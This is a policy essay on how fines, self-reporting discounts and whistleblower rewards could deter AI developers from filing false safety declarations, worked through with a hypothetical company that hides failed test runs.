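Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 2.7% of articles. Before AI writing tools became popular, it flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles a month, and most of those flags were probably false alarms. It also flagged only 6 of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used AI, a hit rate of 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true share of articles written with AI would be (2.7 − 1) ÷ (40 − 1), or about 4.4%, which is roughly 315 articles. The 15 articles that disclosed AI use would then be about 5% of those that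 used it. With a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, they would be about 16%. Fifteen articles are too few to estimate a hit rate reliably, and some may have contained too little AI text to count. But both estimates imply that most authors who used AI did not declare it.

The cancer journals had a more precise detector. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, tested it on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT was released and got 40 false alarms, or 0.22%. False alarms at that rate cannot explain the 23% of abstracts it flagged in 2024. But a publisher that received 12,000 human-written abstracts a year would still wrongly suspect AI use in about 26 of them.

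Misses are more common. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) compared the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 105 web articles that were probably all AI-generated. Each missed about 30%, and they disagreed on 19 articles. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram rated a published article as 93% human, although the article credited many of its passages to ChatGPT.

Detectors that examine prose also cannot show whether AI wrote the code or cleaned the data. Fourie found that about four in five classifiable economics disclosures mentioned this kind of work, and that the detector flagged only about one in seven disclosing papers. Most of the economists who disclosed using AI would therefore have passed the detector if they had not disclosed it.

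### What people admit to

ICLR's 64% disclosure rate shows that disclosing AI use can become normal. The conference encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI and announced that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. But much of what authors wrote in these sections was of little use. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 submissions, and shared authorship did not explain the repetition. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing text and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data, the use that the 109 researchers they surveyed thought most needed disclosure. Editing is no doubt far more common than generating data, but it is also the easiest use to admit.

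Only 3 of 1,391 documents submitted for health technology assessment, which helps decide whether a treatment is worth paying for, disclosed any use of AI. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* attributes this mainly to forms that ask whether AI wrote the text, rather than whether it selected the evidence or generated the code, which is what reviewers need to know.

Honest disclosure can also count against authors. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how AI systems that review papers respond to different disclosures. None marked papers down for AI assistance, but all did when authors disclosed that AI had done all the work. He and Bu suspect that fear of such reactions makes authors cautious. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, is less forgiving of their silence. "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI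 Use*.

Penalties for breaking a promise about AI are rare, but ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, imposed them on a large scale. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers who also had papers under review broke rules on AI that they had explicitly agreed to, and that the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The promise had not stopped these reviewers, but it made the penalty easier to justify because they could hardly claim not to know the rule. In 2023, the cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI. Detected use fell for one quarter and then began to rise again.

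### Deezer checks for itself

The streaming service Deezer uses software to detect AI music instead of relying on uploaders to declare it. AI music generators leave faint traces in the audio that people usually can't hear but software can find. Deezer reports in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and as many human ones, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than nine. Spotify, by contrast, relies on record labels to declare AI music voluntarily, according to Wieduwilt in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter*.

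Deezer labels the AI tracks it finds and keeps them out of its recommendations, whatever the uploader says about them. It also withholds royalties from fraudulent streams, which in 2025 made up as much as 85% of all streams of fully AI-generated music. In July 2026 it announced that it would take down AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. An uploader therefore gains very little by lying to Deezer, even without a fine.

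This works because fully AI-generated songs from well-known generators are unusually easy to detect. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers acknowledged their tool recognised only the output of certain generators and that people could get round it. Deezer says its tool has since become better at detecting music from generators it was not trained on. But if a singer records lyrics that AI wrote, the audio contains nothing for Deezer to detect, so listeners will learn about the AI only if the singer tells them.

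## Setting penalties so that lying costs more than telling the truth

Suppose that Northmoor has revenue of $20 billion a year and gains $50 million by leaving the first 200 test runs out of its summary, because it can put the new model to work sooner. Whether the lie pays depends on the gain (*G*), the fine (*F*) and the detection probability (*p*). If Northmoor told many such lies, each would cost it *p* × *F* on average. Lying therefore stops being profitable when

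*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

This way of thinking about law enforcement goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who treated it as a set of public policy choices in *Crime and punishment* (1968). Governments decide how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and how severe the punishment is and what form it takes. For AI, the spending would go on auditors, investigators and lawyers. A legislature can raise the fine at almost no cost, but raising the chance of detection requires funding every year.

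At a 5% chance of detection, a fine would have to be $1 billion to cancel out Northmoor's $50 million gain. At 15% the figure falls to about $333 million, and at 50% to $100 million. A fine of $1 million would not be enough even if Northmoor were certain to be caught, because it would still be $49 million ahead. A fine of 3% of its revenue, or $600 million, would be enough once the chance of detection reached 50 ÷ 600, or about 8.3%.

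That bar is harder to reach than it may sound, because *p* is the product of several chances. Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone outside the company learns of the missing runs, a 50% chance that usable evidence then reaches the authorities, and a 60% chance that they win the case. Then *p* is 9%, barely enough even with a $600 million fine. If the law made Northmoor keep its test logs, and the chance of winning rose to 90%, *p* would be 13.5%.

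The required *p* also depends heavily on the gain from lying, which outsiders will struggle to estimate. Northmoor takes in $50 million in less than a day. If a bad result would have delayed a major product by a month, hiding it might be worth $500 million, and *p* would have to reach 83%. If the gain were above $600 million, a fine of 3% could not deter the lie even if detection were certain.

The formula assumes that Northmoor keeps the $50 million even if it is caught. If it has to give that money up as well as pay the fine, the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *G*) ≥ *G*, and the required detection probability falls from 8.3% to 7.7%.

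Mistakes by the authorities matter more. If they sometimes fine honest companies, telling the truth has an expected cost too, and only the difference between a liar's chance of being fined and an honest company's chance deters lying. With *p* at 10% and no mistakes, a $600 million fine costs a liar $60 million on average, which is enough to deter the lie. If an honest company has a 2% chance of the same fine, the difference falls to 8 percentage points, or $48 million, and lying becomes profitable again. The risk of fining honest companies is another argument for the good-faith exception.

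### What a false declaration costs under current law

The fines in the three American state laws are all far below $50 million. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer pays at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own frontier AI framework. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same two figures and also applies them to a developer that fails to get its yearly audit. If Northmoor sent the same false summary to all three states and each imposed the maximum for a first violation, it would pay $3 million, or 6% of what it gained.

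Lawmakers in California and New York started with higher penalties, but even those would have left Northmoor with a profit. California's was $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The RAISE Act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

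SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, with a maximum of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those maximums would be $100 million and $300 million, which would deter Northmoor at detection probabilities of 50% and about 17%, respectively. The maximums rise as models become more expensive to train, unlike a fixed sum, which matters less each year.

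Illinois also fines developers $1,000 a day for false information, but only in the disclosure statement that identifies the developer. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains the same rule. The fine accrues until the developer corrects the information. At that rate, it would take about 137 years to reach $50 million. A false claim about safety falls under the $1 million and $3 million maximums instead. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that when the governor signed the act, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul called the fines a beginning and said, "One could argue 3 million is not enough."

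European fines are much larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to supplying misleading information and to refusing to let the Commission evaluate the model. For a smaller developer with an annual turnover of €100 million, the €15 million maximum is 15% of turnover.

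*Chapter XII* of the AI Act sets a separate penalty for companies that supply or use AI systems if they mislead a national authority or certification body that asks them for information. The maximum fine is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

| Rule | Maximum for a false declaration | Maximum for Northmoor | Detection probability needed to offset a $50 million gain |
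|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Not possible with one violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million for the first | Not possible with one violation |
| Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | $1,000 a day until corrected | $365,000 a year | Not possible within a century |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $600 million | 8.3% |
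| EU AI Act, Article 99 | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | $200 million | 25% |

Northmoor might expect to pay less than the European maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the developer made under a code of practice. It must also give the developer a hearing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If Northmoor expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, *p* would have to be 83%. The Commission's power to fine these developers dates only from August 2026, so companies have little to base their expectations on.

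Regulators also need to save the largest fines for the worst lies. If Northmoor already faced $600 million for one misleading sentence, forging the logs to support it would add nothing to the fine. A graduated scale gives a company that has told a small lie a reason not to tell a bigger one. The state laws link the penalty to severity, but the difference between zero and $1 million matters little to a company of Northmoor's size.

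The case for small fines is stronger than these sums suggest, because a court judgment also makes the lie public. If exposure cost Northmoor $500 million in lost sales, a *p* of about 10% would deter it even with a fine of $1 million. Almost all of the deterrence would then come from the lost sales. Customers might well leave a company that had lied to them about a product they use, but they have less reason to care about a misleading sentence on an internal model, in a summary they were never allowed to read.

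### Counting lies and counting days

The phrase "per violation" could raise the state maximums considerably, but none of the three acts defines how to count violations. If Northmoor repeats the false sentence in four quarterly summaries, California might count four violations, for a maximum of $4 million. New York's maximum might reach $10 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three. Northmoor would argue that the repeated sentence is a single violation, or that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a penalty for an earlier one. California would need to detect and prove 50 separate violations for the penalties to match the gain.

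Legislators could make each false document, each model and each reporting period a separate violation. Counting each sentence separately would be a mistake because it would penalise a developer for writing a detailed report.

A daily fine gives a company that has lied a reason to correct its declaration quickly, because doing so stops the fine. A one-off fine doesn't, because the maximum is the same whether the company corrects the record after a week or after three years. New York already uses a larger daily fine for social media companies, of up to $15,000 per violation per day, or almost $5.5 million per violation over a year. *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103* applies it to companies that omit or misrepresent information they have to report, among other violations.

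A daily fine would have to be about $137,000 to offset Northmoor's gain within a year if detection were certain, or $913,000 if *p* were 15%. A legislature could instead set the fine as a share of revenue. For Northmoor, $913,000 is less than 2% of average daily revenue.

### When executives have to sign

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but a manager decides what to leave out of the summary. That manager may have a bonus that depends on the release date and may have left by the time the company pays. Even a $600 million fine on the company can fail to deter a manager who expects to gain $2 million and lose nothing.

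In California, New York and Illinois, the fines fall on the developer. Even the contacts named in the New York and Illinois disclosure statements do not have to vouch for the company's safety claims.

An early version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers of certain models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the act. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification. The requirement would have covered developers that had not claimed an exemption on the ground that their model lacked hazardous capabilities.

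Requiring a signature changes how people in the company behave before anyone breaks the law. An executive who could be prosecuted will ask the testing team whether the summary is complete, and will probably want the answer in writing. The written answer would be useful evidence if the team had lied. But perjury generally requires a person to know that a statement is false, which again gives executives a reason not to ask. The Florida court order removes much of that reason by requiring a declaration "after diligent inquiry", and an AI law could borrow the phrase.

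The certificate would also have to cover something specific, such as the number of test runs. Otherwise, personal liability may lead lawyers to write vaguer declarations.

Besides prison, a law could require the company to take back bonuses that depended on a false declaration, and forbid it to reimburse executives for their fines. As with the company's fine, the manager's penalty has to account for the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 15%, losing only the $2 million bonus would cost the manager $300,000 on average, so the total personal penalty would have to be more than $13 million to outweigh the bonus. Few managers could pay that, so deterring them may also require the threat of losing their career or their liberty.

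### A lower penalty for owning up

Once Northmoor has lied, the fine gives it a strong reason to keep quiet. A self-reporting discount is meant to change that. The theory comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which added voluntary admissions to the standard model of law enforcement.

If Northmoor says nothing, it pays *F* with probability *p*, or *p* × *F* on average. If it admits the violation, it pays a smaller penalty, *S*, for certain. A company that cares only about its average costs will come forward if

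*S* ≤ *p* × *F*

With a maximum fine of $600 million and a detection probability of 5%, the penalty for admitting can be at most $30 million. If *p* rises to 15%, the authorities can charge $90 million and Northmoor will still come forward. Better detection brings in more admissions and lets the authorities charge more for each one.

These discounts are much larger than most people would expect. To get an admission, the authorities have to waive 95% of the fine when *p*, the chance of getting caught, is 5%, and 85% when it is 15%. Halving the fine for companies that come forward works only if they would otherwise have at least a 50% chance of getting caught.

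Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authorities save money when a company reports itself, because they do not have to track it down. They add that a company that dislikes risk also benefits, because it swaps an uncertain penalty for a certain one. The discount need not weaken deterrence. If *S* is just below *p* × *F*, a company considering a lie faces almost the same expected cost as before.

A penalty that is too low does weaken it. If admitting cost $10 million, Northmoor could hide the result, collect its $50 million, confess and keep $40 million. *S* must therefore be at least as large as the gain:

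*G* ≤ *S* ≤ *p* × *F*

*S* has to include every cost of the admission to the company, including any profit it must hand back. At a detection probability of 15%, any *S* from $50 million to $90 million satisfies both conditions. At 8.3%, only $50 million does. At 5%, no value does, because the highest penalty Northmoor would accept is $30 million and the lowest that would deter it is $50 million. A discount can make good enforcement cheaper, but it cannot make up for a fine and a detection probability that are too low.

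The discount for confessing should also depend on when the company confesses. Suppose that the researcher who saw the first 200 runs resigns and hires a lawyer. Northmoor now thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, so silence would cost $300 million on average, and it would rather confess and pay $90 million. If the discount is still available at that point, the best plan is to lie at first and confess only if getting caught becomes likely. The discount should therefore end once a tip has arrived or an investigation has begun, even if the company does not know about it. It should also shrink with time, so that an admission in the first month costs less than one in the second year.

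### The penalty for what the lie conceals

A lie often covers up another violation. Suppose that Northmoor let the new model work unsupervised, although its framework ruled this out after a failure rate above 5%. In California it could pay up to $1 million for breaking its framework and up to another $1 million for lying about it. If both maximums apply, it pays $1 million for certain by telling the truth, or $2 million with probability *p* by lying. Honesty is then cheaper only if *p* is above 50%.

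More generally, if *V* is the fine for the hidden violation, telling the truth costs *V* and lying costs *p* × (*V* + *F*). Honesty is at least as cheap when

*F* ≥ *V* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At a detection probability of 15%, the fine for lying has to be about 5.7 times the fine for the violation the lie conceals. At 5%, it has to be 19 times that fine. All three state laws set the same maximum fine for the lie and the violation.

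Article 99 of the EU's AI Act can make lying cheaper than telling the truth. A company that breaks one of many duties on AI systems can be fined up to 3% of turnover, but misleading the authority when it asks about the breach adds at most 1%. For a company of Northmoor's size, an honest answer could cost $600 million, and a lie could cost $800 million if the authority discovered it and imposed both maximums. On those figures, lying is cheaper on average unless *p*, the chance of discovery, is at least 75%.

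Authorities can narrow the gap by reducing fines for honest companies. Chapter XII of the Act requires them to consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the violation itself. To close the gap at a detection probability of 15%, they would have to reduce the $600 million fine to $120 million or less. The Act gives no figure for this reduction, so a company cannot work out what it would pay if it came forward. Article 101, which covers the developers of general-purpose models, does not specifically mention self-reporting. The three state acts contain no discount, although their officials could presumably ask for less than the maximum. A published scale of discounts would give companies a stronger reason to come forward than the possibility of leniency does.

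### What happened when polluters could confess

The best evidence on self-reporting discounts comes from environmental law. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive all of the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. If the company found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA can waive 75% of the punitive part. In both cases, the agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rules.

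With the full discount, Northmoor would pay back only its $50 million gain. That is within the workable range if *p* is 15%, but not if it is 5%. If the $600 million consisted of the $50 million gain and a punitive part of $550 million, the 75% discount on the punitive part would leave a bill of $187.5 million. Northmoor would accept that only if it thought it had at least a 31% chance of getting caught.

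Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compiled a dataset of disclosures under the policy to examine which facilities came forward. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the theory, because enforcement makes detection seem more likely and immunity reduces the risk of punishment for admitting a violation. But regulators don't choose their targets at random. The facilities they target may have more violations to report, which could explain part of the first result.

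A company might also confess to something minor so that inspectors leave it alone. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators did shift enforcement effort away from companies that reported themselves. These companies also complied better with the rules afterward and improved their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been justified. However, the companies that volunteered may have been the ones already determined to improve, and a discount would not necessarily have the same effect on others.

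AI regulators cannot count on the same response. Environmental inspectors can visit a plant and measure what comes out of it, and a company that has just been inspected knows it could be inspected again. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such way to check a developer's summary. If companies confess because they expect inspections, offering them lower penalties without inspections will probably produce few confessions.

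### Making an admission less costly

The fine may be the smallest part of what an admission would cost Northmoor. An admission could also give customers evidence for a lawsuit, reveal a weakness to competitors and frighten investors. These costs all count towards *S*. If Northmoor expected lawsuits to cost it $60 million, the state could charge at most $30 million for an admission at a detection probability of 15%. At 5%, Northmoor would stay silent even if the state waived the whole penalty.

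A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Kolt and colleagues suggest modelling one for AI developers on those in environmental and financial regulation. The difficult part is deciding what it should protect. A narrow version would stop anyone from using the company's report as evidence, but let them sue over the incident if they could prove it another way. A broad version would rule out any claim over the incident, so an injured person could lose their compensation because the company had reported itself first. The narrow version seems better because it removes the added legal risk of reporting without reducing the company's liability for its original conduct.

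The safe harbour should also require a complete report. If Northmoor admitted that it had reworded a test but left out the 18 failures, it should lose its protection for the whole report. Otherwise it could disclose only the harmless facts and still be protected.

Kolt and colleagues also propose a kind of deposit for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay in advance and get the money back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. The regulator would already have the money if it found a false declaration, but the possible penalty shrinks with each repayment. Suppose Northmoor deposits $500 million and gets back $100 million a year. With *p* at 15%, the expected loss from a lie at the start would be $75 million, more than Northmoor would gain from it. After three repayments, only $200 million is left and the expected loss falls to $30 million. Holding back most of the deposit until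 the end would preserve the incentive for longer.

Confidentiality also lowers the cost of an admission, but it can reduce the chance of catching a liar. Suppose that publicity would cost Northmoor $40 million and that *p* is 15% when its declarations are public. Staying silent would cost $90 million on average, so the state could charge up to $50 million for an admission. If everything were confidential, Northmoor would avoid the cost of publicity, but fewer people could spot a false statement. If *p* fell to 8% as a result, the state could charge at most $48 million. It would have gained nothing, and the original lie would have become slightly profitable.

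A regulator can avoid much of this trade-off by publishing routine declarations, apart from details that would be dangerous to reveal, and keeping voluntary admissions confidential, at least until the company has fixed the problem. The three state laws give a company's incident reports and internal-risk summaries the same secrecy whether or not the company admits to anything.

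## Setting the reward for insiders who expose a false declaration

The researcher who saw the 18 failures could raise the detection probability more than any outside inspector could. So far, though, speaking up would only cost the researcher money. A reward could change that if it compensates for the risk and the law ties it to a fine large enough to fund it.

### How existing programmes pay

Most proposals for AI start from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. A whistleblower must give the SEC original, timely and credible information that leads to a successful enforcement action. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, the whistleblower may get between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, as Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains. A whistleblower may therefore get nothing if the company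 cannot pay its fine.

Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, a whistleblower can sue the company on the government's behalf without waiting for an agency to act. This is called a *qui tam* action. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* puts the whistleblower's share at 15% to 30% of what the government collects. The share is at least 25% if the whistleblower pursues the case without the government.

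In a third type of programme, which *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) calls the discretionary award model, officials decide whether to pay whistleblowers. The US tax authority, the IRS, used to work this way, with a maximum award of 15%. Since Congress changed the law in 2006, the IRS has had to pay 15% to 30%, and whistleblowers can appeal against the amount, according to *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017). A right to the money matters because few people will risk their careers for a payment that officials may refuse.

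None of these programmes clearly covers Northmoor's researcher. The SEC might act if Northmoor had misled investors, and the False Claims Act might apply if it had lied to win a federal contract. But Northmoor put its false sentence in a confidential summary for a California emergency office. Rewarding the researcher would require a new clause in the AI law. Copying the SEC's clause word for word would not work, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

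### What the researcher stands to win and lose

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Suppose that Northmoor's researcher also has $2 million to lose. Call this loss *L*, the researcher's share of the fine *s*, and the chance that a tip leads to a fine *q*. On average, reporting pays for itself if

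*q* × *s* × *F* ≥ *L*

If the researcher has a 10% chance of getting a reward worth 30% of the fine, the fine has to be $2 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.3), or about $67 million. The reward would then be $20 million.

| Chance that the tip succeeds | Fine needed with a 30% share | Fine needed with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $67 million | $200 million |
| 30% | $22 million | $67 million |
| 50% | $13 million | $40 million |

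Under SB 53, a reward of 30% of the maximum fine would be $300,000. With a 10% chance of success, that is worth $30,000 on average, against a loss of $2 million. Even a researcher who was certain to win would lose $1.7 million overall. The European maximum fine of $600 million would produce a reward of $60 million to $180 million, worth at least $6 million on average at the same odds.

The break-even figure of $67 million is too low to persuade most people. At that level the researcher has a 90% chance of losing $2 million and getting nothing back, and someone whose savings are mostly in company stock would probably refuse such a bet. The researcher also cannot know in advance whether their share will be 30% or 10%, and the chance of success depends partly on who runs the agency. Debevoise reports that the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall from earlier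 years.

A delayed reward is worth less. If the money arrives after five years and the researcher discounts future income by 10% a year, the break-even fine rises from $67 million to about $107 million. In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced a $25 million programme meant to pay a sizeable part of each reward much sooner (Viviani, 2026, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*). It covers certain healthcare offences and fraud against government programmes, not AI.

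However, assuming that the $2 million loss is certain raises the estimate of the fine needed, and some whistleblowers keep their jobs and shares. If the researcher had only a 50% chance of losing the money, a fine of $33 million would be enough.

### Givati's theory of the best reward

A reward large enough to persuade one researcher to report may not be the right size for a whole industry. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it, knowing they would suffer personally for doing so. The reward has to make a report likely enough that the employer obeys the law.

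A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that reporting would cost an employee somewhere between nothing and a maximum, *C*, with every amount in between equally likely. Employees report if the average value of the reward, *q* × *R*, is more than their own cost, so the chance of a report is *q* × *R* ÷ *C*. The report then succeeds with probability *q*. Leaving aside other ways of getting caught, the detection probability is the product of the two, and it has to be at least *G* ÷ *F* for the fine to offset the gain from lying. The smallest reward that achieves this is

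*R* = *G* × *C* ÷ (*q*² × *F*)

If Northmoor's gain is $50 million, the fine is $600 million, the maximum personal cost of reporting is $4 million and a tip has a 50% chance of succeeding, the reward must be about $1.3 million. One employee in six would report for that sum, and half of the reports would succeed, which gives the required 8.3% chance of exposure.

| What changes | Reward needed |
|---|---|
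| Nothing | $1.3 million |
| The maximum personal cost doubles to $8 million | $2.7 million |
| The fine falls to $200 million | $4 million |
| The chance of success halves to 25% | $5.3 million |

Halving the chance that a report succeeds quadruples the required reward, because fewer employees come forward and fewer of their reports succeed. At a 10% chance, the reward would have to be about $33 million. Below 8.3%, no reward would be large enough, because Northmoor would still expect to gain by lying even if every employee reported. Spending on competent investigators therefore reduces the reward the state has to offer.

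Givati points out that exposing a minor violation may call for a larger reward than exposing a serious one, because the law usually sets lower fines for minor violations. In the table, cutting the fine to a third triples the reward needed, but a reward set at a fixed percentage of the fine would fall to a third. Givati also found that the rules the IRS and SEC use to choose a percentage in each case included none of the factors in the theory: the violator's gain, the whistleblower's personal cost and the chance that a report succeeds.

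There are limits to how high the reward should be. In Givati's 2016 model, the best reward is zero if reporting would ruin the whistleblower, because the harm to that person outweighs the benefit of deterring the violation. That conclusion is hard to apply to a lie about a risk of mass casualties, where the violation threatens far greater harm. The best reward in the model is also zero if false reports are very likely to succeed. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino conclude in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that where retaliation is severe, both the rewards and the penalties for fraudulent reports have to be larger.

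### Why the reward must stay below the fine

A legislature could try to fix SB 53 by leaving the fine at $1 million and offering the researcher a fixed $20 million from public funds. But Northmoor and the researcher could then arrange a false declaration. The researcher would report it, Northmoor would pay $1 million, and they would have $19 million to divide. Beri and Baker (2026) conclude in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the reward has to be smaller than the penalty to prevent this.

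A company can benefit from collusion even below that limit. If Northmoor expected to be caught, it could ask a loyal employee to report it first and hand back the reward. Its net loss from a $600 million fine would then be $420 million with a 30% reward, or $60 million with a 90% reward. Barring people who took part in the violation from the reward, as the Justice Department does in a pilot programme it began in 2024, makes such arrangements riskier. But the same rule can exclude a junior employee who drafted the false sentence on a manager's orders and now wants to report it.

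The limit also determines what SB 53's fines can achieve. If the chance of success is 10%, a researcher with $2 million to lose needs a reward of at least $20 million, so the fine must exceed $20 million whatever form the reward takes.

Keeping the reward below the fine leaves room for a different deal, in which the company pays the insider to stay silent. Suppose the fine is $600 million, the share is 30% and the researcher's tip has a 10% chance of success. Reporting would earn the researcher $18 million on average, or $16 million after subtracting the $2 million loss. A report would cost Northmoor $60 million on average, so any payment between $16 million and $60 million would leave both better off than a report would. A larger reward raises the payment needed to keep the researcher silent but can't rule out such deals, so the law has to ban them. An SEC rule already forbids anyone to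 impede a person from contacting the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement, although Debevoise notes that the SEC has recently put less emphasis on enforcing the rule.

### A share, a fixed sum or a capped share

The three forms of reward give very different results as the fine changes. Here the fixed sum and the cap are both $20 million, the amount Northmoor's researcher needs if the chance of success is 10%.

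| Fine collected | 30% share | Fixed sum | 30% share with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | $20 million, which invites collusion | $300,000 |
| $67 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $600 million | $180 million | $20 million | $20 million |

A reward set as a share of the fine can never exceed it, and it gives the whistleblower a reason to bring evidence of the whole violation. But it can also reward delay. Under a daily fine of $913,000, a researcher with a 30% share would gain about $274,000 for each day they waited. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only the fines that had built up by the day the researcher learned of the lie, or by cutting the share for unexplained delay.

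If the reward is a fixed sum, an employee knows exactly how much a successful tip would pay, which matters a lot when they are about to consult a lawyer and perhaps a spouse. But a legislature that set one sum for every case would overpay for some tips and underpay for others, and would have to reduce the reward whenever the fine was too small to cover it.

A cap on the reward prevents a single tip from earning someone a fortune and leaves more of the fine for public use. But it is hard to set because AI researchers' potential losses vary so much. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An employee with $50 million at stake would need a reward of $100 million even with a 50% chance of success. A cap of $20 million would make the reward too small for many senior staff, who are likely to know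 the most.

For AI, a share with a high cap seems the best of these options if fines are on the European scale. With fines of $1 million, the choice of option hardly matters.

### When a large reward discourages an early warning

Northmoor's researcher could have objected before the false summary went out. A warning to a senior manager might have stopped it, and would have been better for everyone than a lawsuit two years later. But if Northmoor had corrected the summary, there would have been no violation and so no reward.

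*How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) models an employee's choice between warning the company before an offence and reporting it to the authorities afterwards. An employee who prevents the offence by warning the company gives up the chance of a reward, but avoids the personal losses that come with reporting to the authorities. For employees who can raise a concern easily, avoiding those losses can be worth more than a moderate reward. Once the reward passes a certain size, most of them do better by keeping quiet until the company breaks the law and then reporting it. A $180 million reward would give a researcher a strong reason not to speak up early.

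Eligibility rules can also discourage employees from reporting internally first. The Justice Department's 2024 pilot pays only for information the department does not already have, so an employee who tells the company first may lose the reward if the company then reports to prosecutors before the employee does. The department tries to offset this by giving the company up to 120 days after an internal complaint to report itself. A company that does so and meets the other conditions can normally expect to avoid prosecution, even if the whistleblower has already contacted the department.

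That is more lenient than ending the self-reporting discount as soon as a tip arrives, so it deters lying less, but it gives managers a reason to welcome an internal complaint and act on it quickly. An AI law could keep more of the deterrent by shortening the period to a few weeks and protecting the employee's place in the queue, so that someone who warned the company first would still qualify for a reward if it lied anyway.

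Employers may also respond to rewards by being more cautious about whom they hire and what they let employees see. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, models an employer that may turn away a productive worker for fear of a later report. An AI developer needs researchers, but it could let fewer of them see complete test results. Requiring developers to keep full logs and record who had access to them would make such restrictions harder to hide.

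### Proposals for an AI reward office

Beri and Baker, researchers at the University of Oxford and RAND, have made the most detailed proposal for AI. They want a central office for the whole industry to receive and investigate tips, pay rewards and protect whistleblowers. They base the design on 30 past whistleblowing cases, few of which involved the prospect of an official reward.

Beri and Baker start from the SEC's range of 10% to 30% but suggest a higher percentage for AI unless the fines are large enough to provide the extra incentive. Following Givati, they argue that developers can gain a great deal by breaking the rules, and that employees risk lucrative careers in an industry where many people know one another. They also recommend letting people submit tips anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and offering advice to employees who are unsure whether they saw a violation.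 That advice would help Northmoor's researcher, who may wonder whether the reworded test was legitimate.

Raising the percentage would do little while American fines stay at their current level. An increase from 30% to 60% would double the researcher's reward under SB 53 to $600,000, still far less than $2 million. Beri and Baker recognise that the rewards depend on the fines, and recommend fines high enough to offset what companies gain by breaking the law. Their proposal therefore works only as a package, because an office without higher fines would do little more than receive reports.

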